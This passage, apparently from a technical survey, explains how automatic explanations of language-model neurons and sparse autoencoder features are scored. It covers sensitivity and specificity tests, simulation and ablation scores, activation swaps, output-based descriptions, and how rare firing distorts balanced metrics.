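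The researchers used separate texts for the two kinds of error. To measure sensitivity, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted an explanation and write a sentence around each, then checked whether the neuron was active on the word or phrase. To measure specificity, they searched a large collection of text for tokens that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether those fitted the explanation. They checked the resulting sentences by hand and found that more than 95% were valid. Most mistakes involved spelling, which they checked with a program instead.

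The average sensitivity was 0.64 and the average specificity 0.50, which Huang and colleagues report as precision and recall, respectively, because they treat the explanation as the predictor. The mean F1 score was 0.56, compared with zero for explanations paired with random neurons. The explanations therefore contain real information, but about half of what activates these neurons doesn't fit the explanations.

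A neuron with the explanation "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. Another, supposedly for color words, was active on "violet" and "pink" but not on "magenta".

Simulation can miss such errors because random excerpts rarely contain a counterexample, as in the "stop" example. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that is active only on "2000" but is explained as "the years 2000 and 2001". Its sensitivity is 50% if the test contains both years equally often. But if one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", the five random excerpts of a top-and-random test have only about a 0.5% chance of revealing the error.

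Among the 300 neurons, the correlation between the simulation score and F1 was −0.1, so a reader can't use the score to choose the most reliable explanations within this group. This doesn't show that simulation scores are useless in general, because every neuron in the sample had scored at least 0.8, which left little variation in the score.

The two averages also depend on the definition of "active". Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero as active, so a faint response to an unrelated word lowered specificity as much as a strong one. A higher cutoff would probably have increased specificity and reduced sensitivity.

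Vague wording also makes explanations hard to test, particularly for sensitivity, because the tester has to decide what an explanation covers before writing examples. More than 30% of GPT-4's explanations contain the phrase "related to". "Mentions of pizza and related food items" could include all Italian food or only pizza toppings. "Years, mostly from the 1980s and 2000s" leaves it unclear whether the neuron should activate on 1995. Huang and colleagues removed ambiguous sentences from their test, which was fair to the explanations but may have made them look more precise than they are. Their separate test of whether the neurons influence the model's output gave even less support to the explanations.

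### Below the strongest activations

Specificity can vary with the strength of the activation, so measuring it only at a high cutoff may reveal little about the rest of a neuron's activity. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much the rest matters in ResNet-50, an image network. They set one neuron at a time to zero and recorded the change in the network's accuracy and loss (a measure of its prediction error) on each image. They then added up the sizes of these changes and calculated what share came from the images that activated the neuron most.

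| Images included, from the highest activation down | Share of the neuron's total effect |
|---|---|
| Top 0.2% | 1.5% |
| Top 2% | 10% |
| Top 10% | 31% |
| Top 50% | 77% |

The strongest activations matter more per image than the others, but they are so few that they account for very little of the total effect. They matter more in later layers. The top 10% of images accounted for 12% of the effect in the first layer and 39% in the last group of layers. These figures come from dense neurons in an image model, and the effect of a unit that is inactive on nearly every input would presumably be much more concentrated.

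Weaker activations can also have a different meaning from stronger ones. Oikarinen and Weng found a neuron that responds to snow and skiing when its activation is high and to dog-like animals when it is lower.

A test across the whole range needs no cutoff if it uses the activations themselves, as ordinary correlation does. Oikarinen and Weng also changed the form of the explanation. In their method, an explanation is a weighted list of concepts, and the predicted activation for an image $x$ is

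$$s(x)=\sum_i w_i\,P(c_i\mid x),$$

where $P(c_i\mid x)$ is the probability that concept $c_i$ is present and $w_i$ is its weight. A neuron with two roles can then have a high weight for skiing and a lower one for dogs. This fits more of the neuron's behavior but, as with the list rule, a good fit doesn't mean that the neuron has one meaning.

### Sensitivity on newly written text

Specificity is easier to measure than sensitivity, because the texts to check are the ones that activate the unit. Measuring sensitivity requires texts that contain the concept, whether or not they activate the unit. Finding them by labeling a large collection takes a lot of work when the concept is rare, so researchers often have a language model write new examples, as Huang and colleagues did.

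If the unit is inactive on many of those examples, either the explanation is too broad or the unit fails to respond to some cases of its own concept. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tried to remove the first possibility by leaving out the explanation. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Collect 15 short excerpts that activate a feature. Ten contain its strongest activations, and the other five come from a draw that favors stronger ones.
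2. Give the excerpts to GPT-4.1-mini and have it write ten new texts of the same kind.
3. Run the new texts through the subject model and check whether the feature is active.
4. Take the share of new texts that activate the feature as its sensitivity.

In early trials, adding an automatic explanation to the prompt made the new texts less likely to activate the feature. Tian and colleagues think this is because such explanations are sometimes too general and imprecise, which agrees with what Huang and colleagues found for neurons.

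Tian and colleagues applied the method to a sparse autoencoder with about a million features, trained on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. Most of the 2,061 features they tested had high sensitivity. Of the 1,347 with an automatic interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 had 0.2 or less. They say that many interpretable features have poor sensitivity, although 82 is only about 6% of the group. The correlation between the two scores was 0.24, so interpretability is a poor predictor of sensitivity.

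A low result could also mean that GPT-4.1-mini wrote bad examples. Human judges checked this by comparing new texts with a feature's real excerpts, without knowing where the new texts came from. They rated 79% of the generated texts that had failed to activate a feature as "indistinguishable" from the real excerpts, compared with 83% of texts that did activate it. The comparison included only 62 generated texts and about two dozen real ones, but the judges easily recognised texts written for other features, so the failures were probably due to the features rather than the examples.

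Feature absorption is one known cause of low sensitivity. Training penalizes a sparse autoencoder for using many features at once, so a general feature such as "math" may stay inactive when a more specific one, such as "algebra", already covers the text. Looking only at the math feature's strongest activations won't show that it misses some math text.

Average sensitivity was also lower in larger autoencoders, at between 0.92 and 0.94 with 65,000 features and between 0.85 and 0.87 with a million. Tian and colleagues excluded any feature with fewer than 15 activating excerpts in two million tokens, and any that often stopped activating when they shortened its excerpts. This removed 51% of the features at the smaller size and 79% at the larger one. They suggest applying the method to neurons too, with a threshold for counting a neuron as active, but the filter would exclude the units of a sparse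 layer that activate least often.

Tests on generated inputs favor narrow concepts. Suppose a neuron responds to pets, but its explanation is "dog". A model asked for pictures that match the explanation will produce dogs, and the neuron will be active on all of them. The test never includes a cat, so it can't show that "dog" is too narrow. Comparing the generated pictures with ordinary ones doesn't help much, because researchers usually label all the ordinary pictures as lacking the concept, although some contain dogs, so the labels already resemble those in the missing labels test. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that such studies therefore tend to choose metrics that missing labels don't affect, and these metrics can't penalize a narrow explanation.

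Leaving out the explanation doesn't remove this bias. Two-thirds of the excerpts in Tian and colleagues' prompt contain a feature's strongest activations. If those were all about dogs, the new texts would be too, and a pet feature would get a perfect score without being tested on cats. Oikarinen and colleagues recommend combining sensitivity on generated text with specificity on existing text, as Huang and colleagues did with F1. The explanation "dog" would then lose points for every text about cats that activates the neuron.

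### Starting from the concept

All of these tests begin with a unit and look for its concept. Probing begins with a concept and looks for units that detect it. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts, from a model's internal activations, whether a concept is present in the text. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, limited their probes to at most $k$ neurons, a method known as $k$-sparse probing. If $a_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$ and $S$ is the chosen set, the probe predicts that the concept is present when

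$$\sum_{i\in S} w_i a_i+b>0,\qquad |S|\le k.$$

The researcher labels a set of texts for a concept, such as "this text is in French", and records the activations of every neuron in a layer. An algorithm then selects the $k$ most useful neurons, fits the weights $w_i$ and the constant $b$, and tests the probe on texts that were not used for fitting. With $k=1$, the probe is a cutoff on a single neuron's activation.

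Finding the best set is hard for larger $k$ because a layer of 4,096 neurons contains over 11 billion sets of three. A quick method ranks neurons by how much their average activation differs between texts with and without the concept. Gurnee and colleagues also fitted probes with many neurons and repeatedly discarded those with the smallest weights. For small $k$, they used an algorithm that can prove it has found the best set among the neurons left after an initial filter.

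"Finding Neurons in a Haystack" probed for more than 100 concepts in seven models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. In early layers, many concepts, including compound words such as "social security", required a combination of polysemantic neurons. In middle layers, single neurons appeared to be dedicated to broader contexts, such as Python code. Larger models needed fewer neurons per concept on average, but the trend varied by concept.

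A probe treats neurons as classifiers, so the probe's precision corresponds to specificity and its recall to sensitivity. High recall with low precision suggests that the neuron is polysemantic or represents something more general than the concept. High precision with low recall suggests that it represents something more specific, such as French nouns rather than French in general.

These conclusions depend on which texts are used as examples without the concept. Suppose a researcher wants to find a neuron for politicians. If the texts contain only the names of politicians and other people, a neuron for anything political will separate the two groups just as well as a neuron for politicians. If they contain politicians' names and random words, a neuron for people in general will do well, because few random words are names. Averaging activations over whole passages creates a similar problem,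 since a neuron for French nouns and one for French verbs could both identify French text.

Probes that use more neurons also need a baseline. Huang and colleagues fitted probes to groups of neurons with similar explanations and to randomly chosen groups. Probes on the matched neurons had an F1 score of 0.60 with one neuron and 0.73 with 16, while probes on random neurons had 0.29 and 0.69. With 16 neurons, most of the score therefore did not depend on the explanations.

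A good result at $k=1$ avoids most of that problem, but it covers only the texts in the probing dataset. A neuron that perfectly separates Python from other programming languages has 100% specificity and sensitivity on a dataset of code, but it could also be active on recipes, and the probe would not detect this. The probe also misses activations below its cutoff, even when they occur on unrelated text. Gurnee and colleagues therefore describe their Python neuron and others like it as only seemingly monosemantic, and say that conclusive claims about monosemanticity are not yet possible.

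A bad probing result at $k=1$ means that no single neuron in the layer detects the concept well on the texts tested, but the neurons may respond to other concepts that nobody labeled. Probing can therefore estimate how many concepts on a fixed list have a single unit that detects them, but not what share of a network's units a person could understand.

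## Intervention tests

A neuron might be active on every full stop and on nothing else. The explanation "full stops" would then have perfect specificity and sensitivity, and a good simulator would give it a score near 1. But the explanation doesn't describe what the neuron does. The neuron could make the next word more likely to be capitalized, or add one to a running count of sentences that affects when the model ends a paragraph. It could also have no effect, if its value vector points in a direction that no later part of the network responds to.

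A researcher can test what a neuron does by setting its activation to zero and running the model again. If the neuron promotes capital letters, capitalized words become less likely straight after a full stop. If it counts sentences, the next word barely changes, but the model's paragraphs get longer. Huang and colleagues distinguish between concepts that a network encodes, which one can read from its activations, and concepts that it uses. Specificity, sensitivity and simulation scores can show only that a unit encodes a concept.

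### The ablation score

Bills and colleagues defined an intervention test alongside their simulation score. It replaces a neuron's real activations with the simulator's predictions while the model runs. If the explanation is good, the model's output should hardly change. Atkinson and Feucht give the formula as

$$1-\frac{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{AvgJSD}\big(m(x,\,n=s(x))\,\|\,m(x)\big)\big]}{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{AvgJSD}\big(m(x,\,n=\mu)\,\|\,m(x)\big)\big]}.$$

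Here $m(x)$ is the model's normal next-token probabilities at each position of a text $x$. In the numerator, the neuron $n$ takes the simulated activations $s(x)$. In the denominator, it takes its mean activation $\mu$ at every token. AvgJSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, averaged over positions. For two sets of probabilities $P$ and $Q$ with midpoint $M=(P+Q)/2$, the divergence is

$$\mathrm{JSD}=\tfrac12\sum P\ln\frac{P}{M}+\tfrac12\sum Q\ln\frac{Q}{M},$$

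which is zero when the two are identical. The ablation score is therefore 1 if the simulated activations leave the output unchanged, 0 if they do no better than the constant mean, and negative if they do worse.

Suppose the model normally gives a 90% probability to a capitalized word after a full stop. Replacing the real activation with the mean lowers this to 60%, while replacing it with the simulated activation lowers it only to 80%. The divergence from the normal output is 0.063 in the first case and 0.010 in the second. If nothing changes at other tokens, the ablation score is $1-0.010/0.063\approx0.84$.

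Unlike correlation, this score depends on the scale of the predictions. If a simulator always predicted half the true activation, and the neuron's effect on the log-odds of a capital letter were proportional to its activation, the ablation score would be about 0.8 in this example.

According to Atkinson and Feucht, Bills and colleagues mostly used correlation because ablation scoring takes a lot of compute and correlation was a reasonable proxy. Ablation scoring requires two extra runs of the subject model for every neuron and text. With ten excerpts for each of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons, that is about six million runs on top of the simulation, whereas correlation needs only activations the researchers have already recorded.

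The ablation score is an improvement because it gives more weight to prediction errors that affect the model's output. But it still only tests an explanation of when the neuron is active. The explanation "full stops" would get a perfect score whether the neuron promotes capital letters or counts sentences, because the simulated activations would match the real ones. The score is also unstable for a neuron that has almost no effect, since the denominator is then close to zero.

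### Swapping activations between inputs

Huang and colleagues' intervention test checks whether a neuron carries the concept named in its explanation. They start with a task that depends on the concept and the model always gets right, such as completing "The year after 2023 is". They run the model on a second prompt, "The year after 2000 is", and record the neuron's activation. Then they run the first prompt again, replacing the neuron's activation with the recorded one. If the neuron carries the year, the model should now answer 2001 instead of 2024.

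More generally, write $a(s)$ for the neuron's activation on a source prompt $s$, and $b$ for the base prompt that receives it. The neuron mediates the concept in this task if

$$\mathrm{out}\big(b;\;a\leftarrow a(s)\big)=\mathrm{out}(s)$$

for every pair of prompts. The score is the percentage of pairs for which this holds. Both activations come from real prompts, so the test never forces a neuron to a value it wouldn't otherwise take.

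Huang and colleagues applied the test to groups of neurons because they expected feed-forward layers to spread concepts over many units. They chose a few common concepts, including numbers, verbs and locations, which covered about 80,000 of GPT-4's explanations for GPT-2 XL. The tasks included converting miles to kilometers, changing the tense of a verb and naming a country's capital. For each concept, they ranked the neurons by explanation score, then swapped the activations of the top 1%, 6%, 12% and so on. They compared this with swapping the same number of random neurons, and with swapping neurons whose activations tracked the relevant words in the test prompts.

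Neurons chosen by GPT-4's explanations did about as well as random neurons on most tasks. They did better than random on tasks involving numbers, but even there, choosing neurons by their activations worked far better. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons that best tracked the relevant words accounted for 80% of the effect, but that 20% is still hundreds of neurons. Huang and colleagues found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the model's answer in the expected way.

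The result for single neurons is weaker evidence than it sounds. The test gives no partial credit, so a neuron that raised the probability of "2001" from 1% to 5% would fail just like one with no effect. If 300 neurons each carry a small part of the year, none can pass alone. A neuron that fails on one task may also matter in another.

The comparison between groups is harder to dismiss because it shows that the test could detect an effect when the group contained the right neurons. Activation-based selection had an advantage because it used the test prompts themselves. But for most of these concepts, choosing neurons at random would have worked about as well as using GPT-4's explanations to decide which ones to edit.

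### Scoring the effect

Instead of checking whether an explanation of the inputs also predicts the outputs, one can explain the outputs directly. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, the paper by Paulo and colleagues that introduced detection and fuzzing, also proposed an intervention score for this purpose. It measures how much easier it is to guess the explanation after reading text that the model wrote during the intervention:

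$$S=\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(z\mid\text{text with the intervention})-\log p(z\mid\text{ordinary text})\big].$$

Here $z$ is the explanation and $p$ is the probability that a second language model, the scorer, continues with $z$ after reading a passage followed by the words "The above passage contains an amplified amount of". If the explanation is "reputation" and its probability is 1% after ordinary text and 5% after text with the intervention, that pair contributes $\ln5\approx1.6$.

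For each feature of a sparse autoencoder, Paulo and colleagues took 40 prompts that activated it, from weakly to strongly, and cut each one off at the first active token. An explainer saw ten of the prompts, along with the tokens whose probability rose most when the researchers amplified the feature, and summarized what the feature promoted. For scoring, the model continued each of the other 30 prompts by up to eight tokens, once normally and once with the feature amplified.

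Without a limit on intervention strength, this score would be easy to inflate. If a researcher amplifies a unit so much that the model repeats one word, anybody can explain the effect. Paulo and colleagues therefore compared interventions that changed the model's output by about the same amount. They measured this change by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the normal and altered next-token probabilities, which is zero when the two are the same. For each feature, they searched for an amplification that brought the average divergence within 10% of a chosen target.

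At equal intervention strength, features of a trained autoencoder scored higher than those of a randomly initialized one, and real explanations scored higher than explanations shuffled between features. The gap between trained and random features grew with intervention strength. Scores were higher in later layers, probably because those layers are closer to the output.

In layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, the intervention score had a slight negative correlation with the fuzzing score. The feature that promotes words about reputation is in this layer, and its input-based explanation got a detection score of only 0.6, not much better than guessing. Paulo and colleagues point out that such a feature is active wherever words about reputation are likely to come next, so describing it by its inputs would mean approximating everything the model computes before that layer.

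A low fuzzing score can therefore mean that the explanation confuses what activates the unit with what the unit does to the output. In *Automating interpretability with agents*, Parkhamchuk and Payne found that explanations from Delphi, the software that Paulo and colleagues released, failed 38% of the time, and they list misidentified output features among the causes. They built an AI agent that could run its own causal experiments, but its explanations scored no better than Delphi's. They aren't sure whether the agent was too weak or the scores had reached a ceiling. If the scores measure only how well an explanation predicts activation, a better account of a unit's effect wouldn't raise them.

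The intervention score also misses effects that only show up in longer text. Eight tokens are enough to reveal more capital letters or more words about reputation, but far too few to reveal that paragraphs have become longer. The sentence-counting neuron would therefore appear to have no explainable effect.

### Descriptions drawn from the output

Gur-Arieh and colleagues developed two cheaper ways of describing what a unit promotes. The first, VocabProj, doesn't run the model at all. It takes the unit's value vector $v$ and applies the step that normally turns the model's final vector into a score for every token:

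$$w=W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(v),$$

where $W_U$ is the matrix of token weights and LayerNorm is a rescaling step. An explainer then summarizes the 50 tokens with the highest scores and the 50 with the lowest. The calculation ignores everything that later layers do to the vector, so its descriptions of a unit's effect are worse in early layers.

The second method, TokenChange, is a real intervention. It runs the model on 32 random excerpts, holds the unit at a high activation, and lists the tokens whose scores change most on average.

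Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested the descriptions by amplifying a unit while the model continued open-ended prompts such as "I think". They used three prompts at four strengths, which gave 12 texts. They then generated a set of 12 texts for each of two random units, also setting the strengths by how much the output changed. A judge read the description and picked the set it matched, so guessing would be right a third of the time.

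For sparse autoencoder features that read the running vector of the small model Gemma 2 2B, descriptions from the strongest activations led the judge to the right set 49.2% of the time, compared with 56.5% for VocabProj and 54.9% for TokenChange. If the judge either recognizes the right set or guesses, it recognized about 24%, 35% and 32% of the sets, respectively. Basing descriptions on a feature's output helps, but most descriptions still don't identify the effect well enough for the judge to recognize the right set.

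The order reversed when the test was to use the description to write sentences that activate the unit. For feed-forward neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, descriptions based on the strongest activations passed 85.6% of the time, compared with 71.2% for VocabProj and 74% for TokenChange. This test is lenient, because a description passes if the sentences written from it activate the neuron more strongly, on average, than neutral sentences do.

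Combining all three kinds of description generally worked best on both tests. On the output test, the combinations reached about 66% for features of the running vector but only 45% to 50% for units in feed-forward layers. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that feed-forward layers change the running vector gradually, which would make it harder to steer with any single unit in them.

They also read and compared the input-based and VocabProj descriptions of 100 features, using only features whose descriptions had passed both tests. The two descriptions were similar for 41% of the features. For 23%, the VocabProj description was a broader version of the input-based one, and for another 23% the two described different aspects that made sense together. They had no clear relation for the remaining 13%. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability Pipelines with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, a blog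 version of the paper, gives the example of a feature that is most active on words such as "Inauguration" and "Election" and promotes "day", "week" and "year". The feature seems to help the model write phrases like "election year".

Output-based descriptions are most useful for units that have no known activating text. In some autoencoders for Gemma 2, up to 29% of features were "dead", meaning they were never active in the available data. A score based on activating examples is undefined for these features, but their value vectors still promote particular tokens. Gur-Arieh and colleagues built prompts from those tokens and activated 62% of the dead features that read the running vector, but only 9.1% of those in feed-forward layers.

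Nearly three-quarters of the successful cases needed only a start-of-text marker and one of the promoted tokens. That proves that the features can be active, but such inputs are unusual, so they provide little evidence of whether the features matter in ordinary writing.

Both methods can describe only what a list of tokens can express. A unit that tracks position would be hard to describe this way, and so would the sentence counter, because no word means "this was the fourth sentence".

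### Pushing every neuron in a model

Interventions on single neurons can now be done at large scale. In 2026, the Neuron Persona Library raised and then lowered the activation of each of a language model's 442,368 feed-forward neurons, one at a time, and asked the model "Who are you?" each time. Of the 884,736 replies, 34,220 (3.9%) described the model as someone or something other than an AI, and another 35,074 were off topic.

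A strange reply shows that a push of that size on that neuron can change the answer to that question, but not that the neuron represents the character in the reply. Suppose a neuron is normally active on recipes and promotes words about kitchens. Pushing it hard while the model answers "Who are you?" might make "I am a chef" the most likely reply, even if the neuron has no effect when someone asks the model to speak as a chef.

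Two further experiments would strengthen the case. The first would have the model play the character without any push, then check whether the neuron is active and whether removing it weakens the performance. The second would push random directions until they change the output by the same amount, then count how often they also produce characters. If they did so in about 3.9% of replies, the single neurons would not be special.

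### Why a unit's effect is hard to isolate

Removing one unit can have little effect when other units do the same thing. Suppose the log-odds of a capital letter start at zero, and two neurons that respond to full stops each add 3. With both neurons active, the probability of a capital is 99.8%. Removing either one lowers it only to 95.3%, but removing both lowers it to 50%. A researcher who tested them one at a time would conclude that neither matters much.

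This happens even though neither neuron's activation changes when the other is removed. Later layers might also respond differently to the altered vector and restore part of what is missing, which would shrink the measured effect further. Huang and colleagues found that neurons in middle and later layers changed the model's answers only when the researchers intervened on several consecutive layers together, which would fit some form of shared work.

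An intervention can also exaggerate a unit's importance by giving it an unnatural activation. For example, a neuron's activation might always stay between 5 and 6. Later layers have learned to work with a constant contribution of about 5, and the neuron's information is in the small variation above it. Setting the neuron to zero also removes the constant, so the model may fail for reasons unrelated to that information. Amplifying the neuron can mislead in the same way, because its effects at 60 may be quite different from its effects in ordinary text, where it never exceeds 6.

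Instead of being set to zero, a neuron's activation can be replaced with its mean or its value on some other text, and the choice between these two can greatly change the result. *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* tested circuits, which are sets of connected components thought to perform a task, by replacing the activations of everything outside them. One circuit scored much higher when the replacements were mean activations rather than activations from other prompts.

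In *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024), Maximilian Li and Lucas Janson note that there is no consensus on the best way to ablate a component. They propose replacing it with whichever constant harms the model's performance least. The component's measured importance is then no higher than it would be with zero, the mean or any other constant, so it excludes damage caused by a badly chosen constant. Li and Janson also consider swaps between parallel prompts, like those of Huang and colleagues. These remove less information, but someone has to write suitable pairs for each task, and complex tasks may not have any.

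### Rare units and whole experts

For a unit that is rarely active, the choice of replacement value hardly matters, because its mean is close to zero and so is its activation on almost any other text. Mean ablation therefore has different effects in sparse and dense layers. If a dense neuron has an activation of 2 on half of all tokens and zero on the rest, its mean is 1, so mean ablation halves its activation where it was active and raises it from zero to 1 everywhere else. A memory slot with an activation of 2 on three tokens in 100,000 has a mean of 0.00006, so mean ablation removes its contribution on those three tokens and changes practically nothing on the others.

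Averaging the effect of deleting a unit over all tokens makes rarely active units look unimportant. Suppose a neuron is active on half of all tokens and a memory slot on 0.003% of them, and deleting either one changes the output by a KL divergence of 0.05 wherever it was active. The average over all tokens is 0.025 for the neuron and 0.0000015 for the slot, and this difference of more than 16,000 times comes entirely from their firing rates. The average is the right measure of how much a unit contributes to the model overall, but a test of whether the unit does what its explanation describes should compare effects only on tokens where it is active.

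The ablation score needs more care, because some of its errors occur where the unit is inactive. Suppose the slot is active on 30 of a million tokens, and the simulator predicts all 30 correctly but also predicts activity on 60 others. If each false activation changes the output as much as deleting a real one, the numerator is twice the denominator and the score is −1. Sixty false predictions would barely affect the dense neuron's score. Restricting the ablation score to active tokens would hide these errors and give the slot a perfect 1, so the restricted score would need a separate measure of sensitivity, which is 33% here.

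Experts have the opposite problem, because removing an expert takes away far more than removing a neuron does. If an expert contains 1,000 neurons and the router selects eight experts for each token, a single expert provides roughly an eighth of the layer's output. Removing it may change the model's text so much that a judge can easily describe the difference, while the effect of removing one neuron is too small to notice. The expert would then look more interpretable only because its effect is larger.

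Comparing units at equal output change corrects for this. Suppose removing the expert gives a divergence of 0.2 on the tokens it processes, and removing a neuron gives 0.002 on the tokens where it is active. For small changes, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the change, so shrinking the expert's contribution by 10% would also give about 0.002. Amplifying the neuron to match the expert's effect instead could require about ten times its normal activation, far outside the usual range. A fair comparison should therefore report how far each unit moved from its normal activation as well as how much the output changed.

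A researcher can remove a selected expert from a sparse layer either by setting its contribution to zero or by letting the router choose the next-best expert in its place. Zeroing measures what the expert contributed, while rerouting measures what the model loses when another expert takes over. Memory slots raise the same choice because their weights sum to one. Setting a slot's value to zero leaves the other slots' weights unchanged, while removing the slot from the lookup redistributes its weight among them.

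Finding enough active tokens can also be difficult. Paulo and colleagues excluded features active on fewer than 200 of ten million tokens. In their larger autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B, about 30% of the features in a layer did not exceed 200 activations. A memory slot active on three tokens in 100,000 would pass with about 300 activations, but much rarer slots would be excluded.

VocabProj has no such minimum. It needs only a fixed value vector, so it is a natural first test for memory slots. It doesn't work for a whole expert, because an expert's output vector changes with the input. Experts need a test that accounts for the input, such as trigger-and-target attribution, which connects the text that activates an expert with the output it promotes.

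## How rare firing and sampling change a score

Balanced tests, with equal numbers of activating and non-activating examples, stop a scorer from doing well by always giving the same answer. They also remove all information about the unit's firing rate. Two units can therefore get the same score even if one's activity is easy to predict in ordinary text and most predictions about the other would be wrong.

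### One balanced score, two firing rates

Suppose two neurons each have an explanation that matches 90% of the tokens on which the neuron is active and 1% of those on which it is inactive. The frequent neuron is active on 10% of ordinary tokens and the rare neuron on 0.1%. On a balanced test of single tokens, both explanations are right for 90% of the active examples and 99% of the inactive ones, which gives a balanced accuracy of $(0.90+0.99)/2=0.945$. In a million tokens of ordinary text, the frequent neuron's explanation matches 90,000 active tokens and 9,000 inactive ones, so about 91% of its matches are correct. The rare neuron's explanation matches 900 active tokens and 9,990 inactive ones, so only about 8% of its matches are correct.

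| | Frequent neuron | Rare neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Active tokens | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Active tokens that match | 90,000 | 900 |
| Inactive tokens | 900,000 | 999,000 |
| Inactive tokens that match | 9,000 | 9,990 |
| All matching tokens | 99,000 | 10,890 |
| Specificity (recall): share of active tokens that match | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Sensitivity (precision): share of matching tokens that are active | 0.91 | 0.08 |
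| F1 | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| Correlation | 0.89 | 0.27 |

Sensitivity is again the share of matching tokens on which the neuron is active, which is the explanation's precision as a predictor of activity. It is $90{,}000/99{,}000\approx0.909$ for the frequent neuron and $900/10{,}890\approx0.083$ for the rare one. Specificity here means the explanation's recall, not the medical quantity of the same name, and is 0.90 for both neurons. F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is $2\times0.90\times0.909/(0.90+0.909)\approx0.90$ for the frequent neuron and $2\times0.90\times0.083/(0.90+0.083)\approx0.15$ for the rare one.

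For the correlation, let $f$ be the firing rate, $s$ the share of active tokens that match and $q$ the share of inactive tokens that match (the false-match rate). The share of all tokens that match is then $g=fs+(1-f)q$. Activity and matching coincide on a share $fs$ of tokens, so their covariance is $fs-fg=f(1-f)(s-q)$. Dividing by the two standard deviations gives

$$\rho=(s-q)\sqrt{\frac{f(1-f)}{g(1-g)}}.$$

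This is $0.89\times\sqrt{0.0900/0.0892}\approx0.89$ for the frequent neuron and $0.89\times\sqrt{0.000999/0.01077}\approx0.27$ for the rare one.

Bayes' rule, written in odds, shows how much better the rare neuron's explanation would need to be:

$$\frac{P(A\mid C)}{P(\text{not }A\mid C)}=\frac{f}{1-f}\times\frac{s}{q}.$$

A match multiplies the odds that the neuron is active by $s/q=90$ in both cases. This raises the odds from 1:9 to 10:1 for the frequent neuron, but only from 1:999 to about 1:11 for the rare one. To reach 10:1, the rare neuron needs $s/q=9{,}990$, which means a false-match rate of about 0.009%, or 90 false matches in the million tokens instead of 9,990. This hundredfold improvement would raise its balanced accuracy only from 0.945 to 0.950.

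Typical tests are also too small to detect such an improvement. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) uses 50 active and 50 inactive texts per feature, and *Sparse Transformer* (2026) uses ten of each to compare sparse neurons (0.866) with dense ones (0.565 to 0.667). If the false-match rate is 1%, 50 inactive examples have a 61% chance of containing no false matches. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.009% would take about 33,000 inactive examples with no false matches.

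One of Quirke and colleagues' features has a perfect score and an explanation about the verb "search" and its variants. But the feature is inactive on a "Search" in a list of book titles, even though it activates elsewhere in that list.

Quirke and colleagues report F1 instead of accuracy because features are inactive far more often than they are active. But they calculate F1 on balanced samples, where both neurons in the example would get 0.94. Balancing removes the firing rate from the sample, so even a metric that handles rare concepts well can't correct for it.

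In simulated neurons, Oikarinen and colleagues found that accuracy and AUC failed to detect doubled labels only when the concept was rare. When the concept was present in more than 10% of inputs, every metric except specificity (which they call recall) detected the doubling.

### Which score is fair to the rare neuron?

The best argument for balanced scores is that the two explanations are equally informative. Each match multiplies the odds of firing by 90, and the rare neuron ends up with lower odds only because its odds were lower to begin with. A person who read both explanations might well understand the two neurons to the same degree.

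The judge's mistakes also lower scores on ordinary text, especially for units that rarely fire. If the judge wrongly matches a perfect explanation to 1% of inactive tokens, a neuron active on about one token in 1,000 will be active on at most about 9% of the matching tokens. For a memory slot active on three tokens in 100,000, the limit would be 0.3%. A comparison of sparse and dense networks on such a score could therefore mostly reflect how often their units fire.

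On the other hand, the rare neuron's explanation is much too broad, since it matches 10,890 tokens and the neuron is active on only 1,000. Anyone who predicted activity wherever the explanation matched would be wrong 11 times out of 12. A balanced test gives the rare neuron credit for an explanation that would be useless for predicting when it is active.

The balanced score measures whether someone with the explanation could tell active examples from inactive ones when shown equal numbers of each. The score on ordinary text measures whether that person could predict the unit's activity while reading. To claim that people can predict what a sparse network's units will do, researchers need the score on ordinary text, even if the balanced score better indicates how informative the explanations are.

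In principle, a researcher could measure $s$ and $q$ on a balanced test and use the known firing rate to calculate the scores on ordinary text. But with only 50 inactive examples, the result is unstable. If none of the 50 matches, the rare neuron is estimated to be active on 100% of matching tokens. One false match raises $q$ to 2% and lowers that estimate to 4%.

### Averaging over units or over activations

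Firing rates also matter when researchers average the scores of many units. A plain average is the expected score of a randomly chosen unit, but if the average is weighted by firing rate, it becomes the expected score of the unit behind a randomly chosen activation. Suppose nine of ten units are each active on 0.1% of tokens and have an F1 of 0.9, and the tenth unit is active on half of all tokens and has an F1 of 0.5. The plain average is 0.86 and the weighted average is 0.51.

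Whether scores were averaged plainly or with weights changed a ranking in Quirke and colleagues' work. They trained transcoders whose activations could only be zero or one, hoping to prevent them from encoding information in the exact strength of an activation. In SmolLM2-135M, a small language model, these binary transcoders matched or beat ordinary ones on the plain average of fuzzing scores in every layer tested, but were often slightly worse on the weighted average.

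The cause was a group of features with very high firing rates and low scores. In one layer, the binary feature that fired most often was active on more than half of all tokens, while no feature of the ordinary transcoder was active on more than 10%. Quirke and colleagues suspect that the information normally carried by weak activations had moved into these features.

They also sorted features into groups by score, with about the same total number of activations in each group, and removed one group at a time. Nearly all groups had the same effect on the model's predictions, except two with very high scores. This supports the weighted average, because it suggests that an activation of a poorly explained feature usually matters as much as any other. But the weighted average can also depend almost entirely on a few very frequent units, so a paper that reports only one of the two averages omits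 important information.

### Too few activations, or no inactive tokens

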